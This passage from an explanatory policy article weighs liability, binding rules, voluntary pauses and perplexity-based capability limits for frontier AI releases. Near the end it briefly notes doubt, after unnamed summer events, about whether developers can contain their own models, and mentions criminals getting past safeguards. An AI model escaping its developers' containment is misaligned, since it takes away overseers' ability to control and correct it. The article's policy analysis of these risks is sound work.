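Liability, a legal duty to compensate victims, could make the developer take more of the harm into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or wait three months for better safeguards. Releasing now earns the company $1 billion and gives users another $2 billion in benefits, but creates a small chance of an attack that costs $500 billion.

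| | 1% chance of the attack | 0.4% chance of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Total benefit of releasing now | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Best choice for everyone together | Wait | Release |
| Developer's choice if it pays nothing | Release | Release |
| Developer's choice if it pays for all the harm | Wait | Wait |
| Developer's choice if it can pay only $50 billion | Release | Release |

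A developer releases too readily if it pays for none of the harm from misuse, but making it pay for all of the harm makes it too cautious in the second case, because it receives only a third of the benefit. Liability also has little effect on a developer that would go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe. A developer with $50 billion to lose has an expected cost of at most $500 million, half of what it earns by releasing. Compulsory insurance could help, if any insurer would cover such a large loss.

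A victim would also have to prove that the model made a difference. That would be difficult when attackers use several companies' models for different steps, or could have used an open-weight one.

Liability for broken promises can also backfire, because a careful legal department will prefer vague promises, which tell outsiders less. The design firm ZURB recounts a lawyer's warning to TechCrunch that an overly specific safety promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it.

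Binding rules take effect before anyone gets hurt, so they don't depend on the developer being able to pay damages. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law makes ignoring a framework riskier, but each developer still writes its own thresholds and can change them. A rule would change developers' incentives more if someone else decided whether their safeguards were adequate.

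OpenAI wants mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and supports a California bill on independent safety assessments. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, a company would lose much less business by delaying a release.

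Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blames the companies for the lack of such rules. He argues that they stalled regulation for years and so created the race they now use as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Even if he is right, a company that helped cause the race may still be unable to end it alone.

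The other possibility is a voluntary agreement between developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a joint safety pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, but the companies may find it hard to agree (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

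Competitors would need to measure such a limit in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. It is a simple figure that different companies could calculate on the same text. But a model can become much better at hacking through practice without getting better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would probably do little to control cyber skill.

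Neither national rules nor an agreement among American companies would bind the Chinese developers who publish the best open-weight models. Either measure would therefore be most effective at controlling the newest skills, which those models don't yet have.

### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. If open-weight developers would catch up in about five months whatever the leaders did, holding a model back would gain little more than those months. But if they catch up partly by training on answers from the leaders' publicly available models, holding it back would also slow them down. The case for general release depends on how often criminals get past the safeguards, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. The case for stopping training depends on whether developers can contain their own models, which this summer's events gave reason to doubt.

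Anthropic's pause will also provide evidence about how rivals respond when one company holds back, which is disputed. If they release stronger models with weak safeguards, that will support the argument in Anthropic's policy. If they also slow down, or if customers stay with Anthropic anyway, the drawbacks of acting alone will have been smaller than Anthropic argued.

People who agree on all these facts could still want different policies. Some may consider only the total expected gains and losses, and accept a small chance of a disastrous attack in return for faster medical research, but others may think it wrong to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it, however much others benefit.

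They may also disagree about the concentration of power. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues that competition between developers helps prevent it. Developers may prevent some attacks by selling their best models only to approved customers or keeping them for their own staff, but a few companies then decide who can use the most capable tools.
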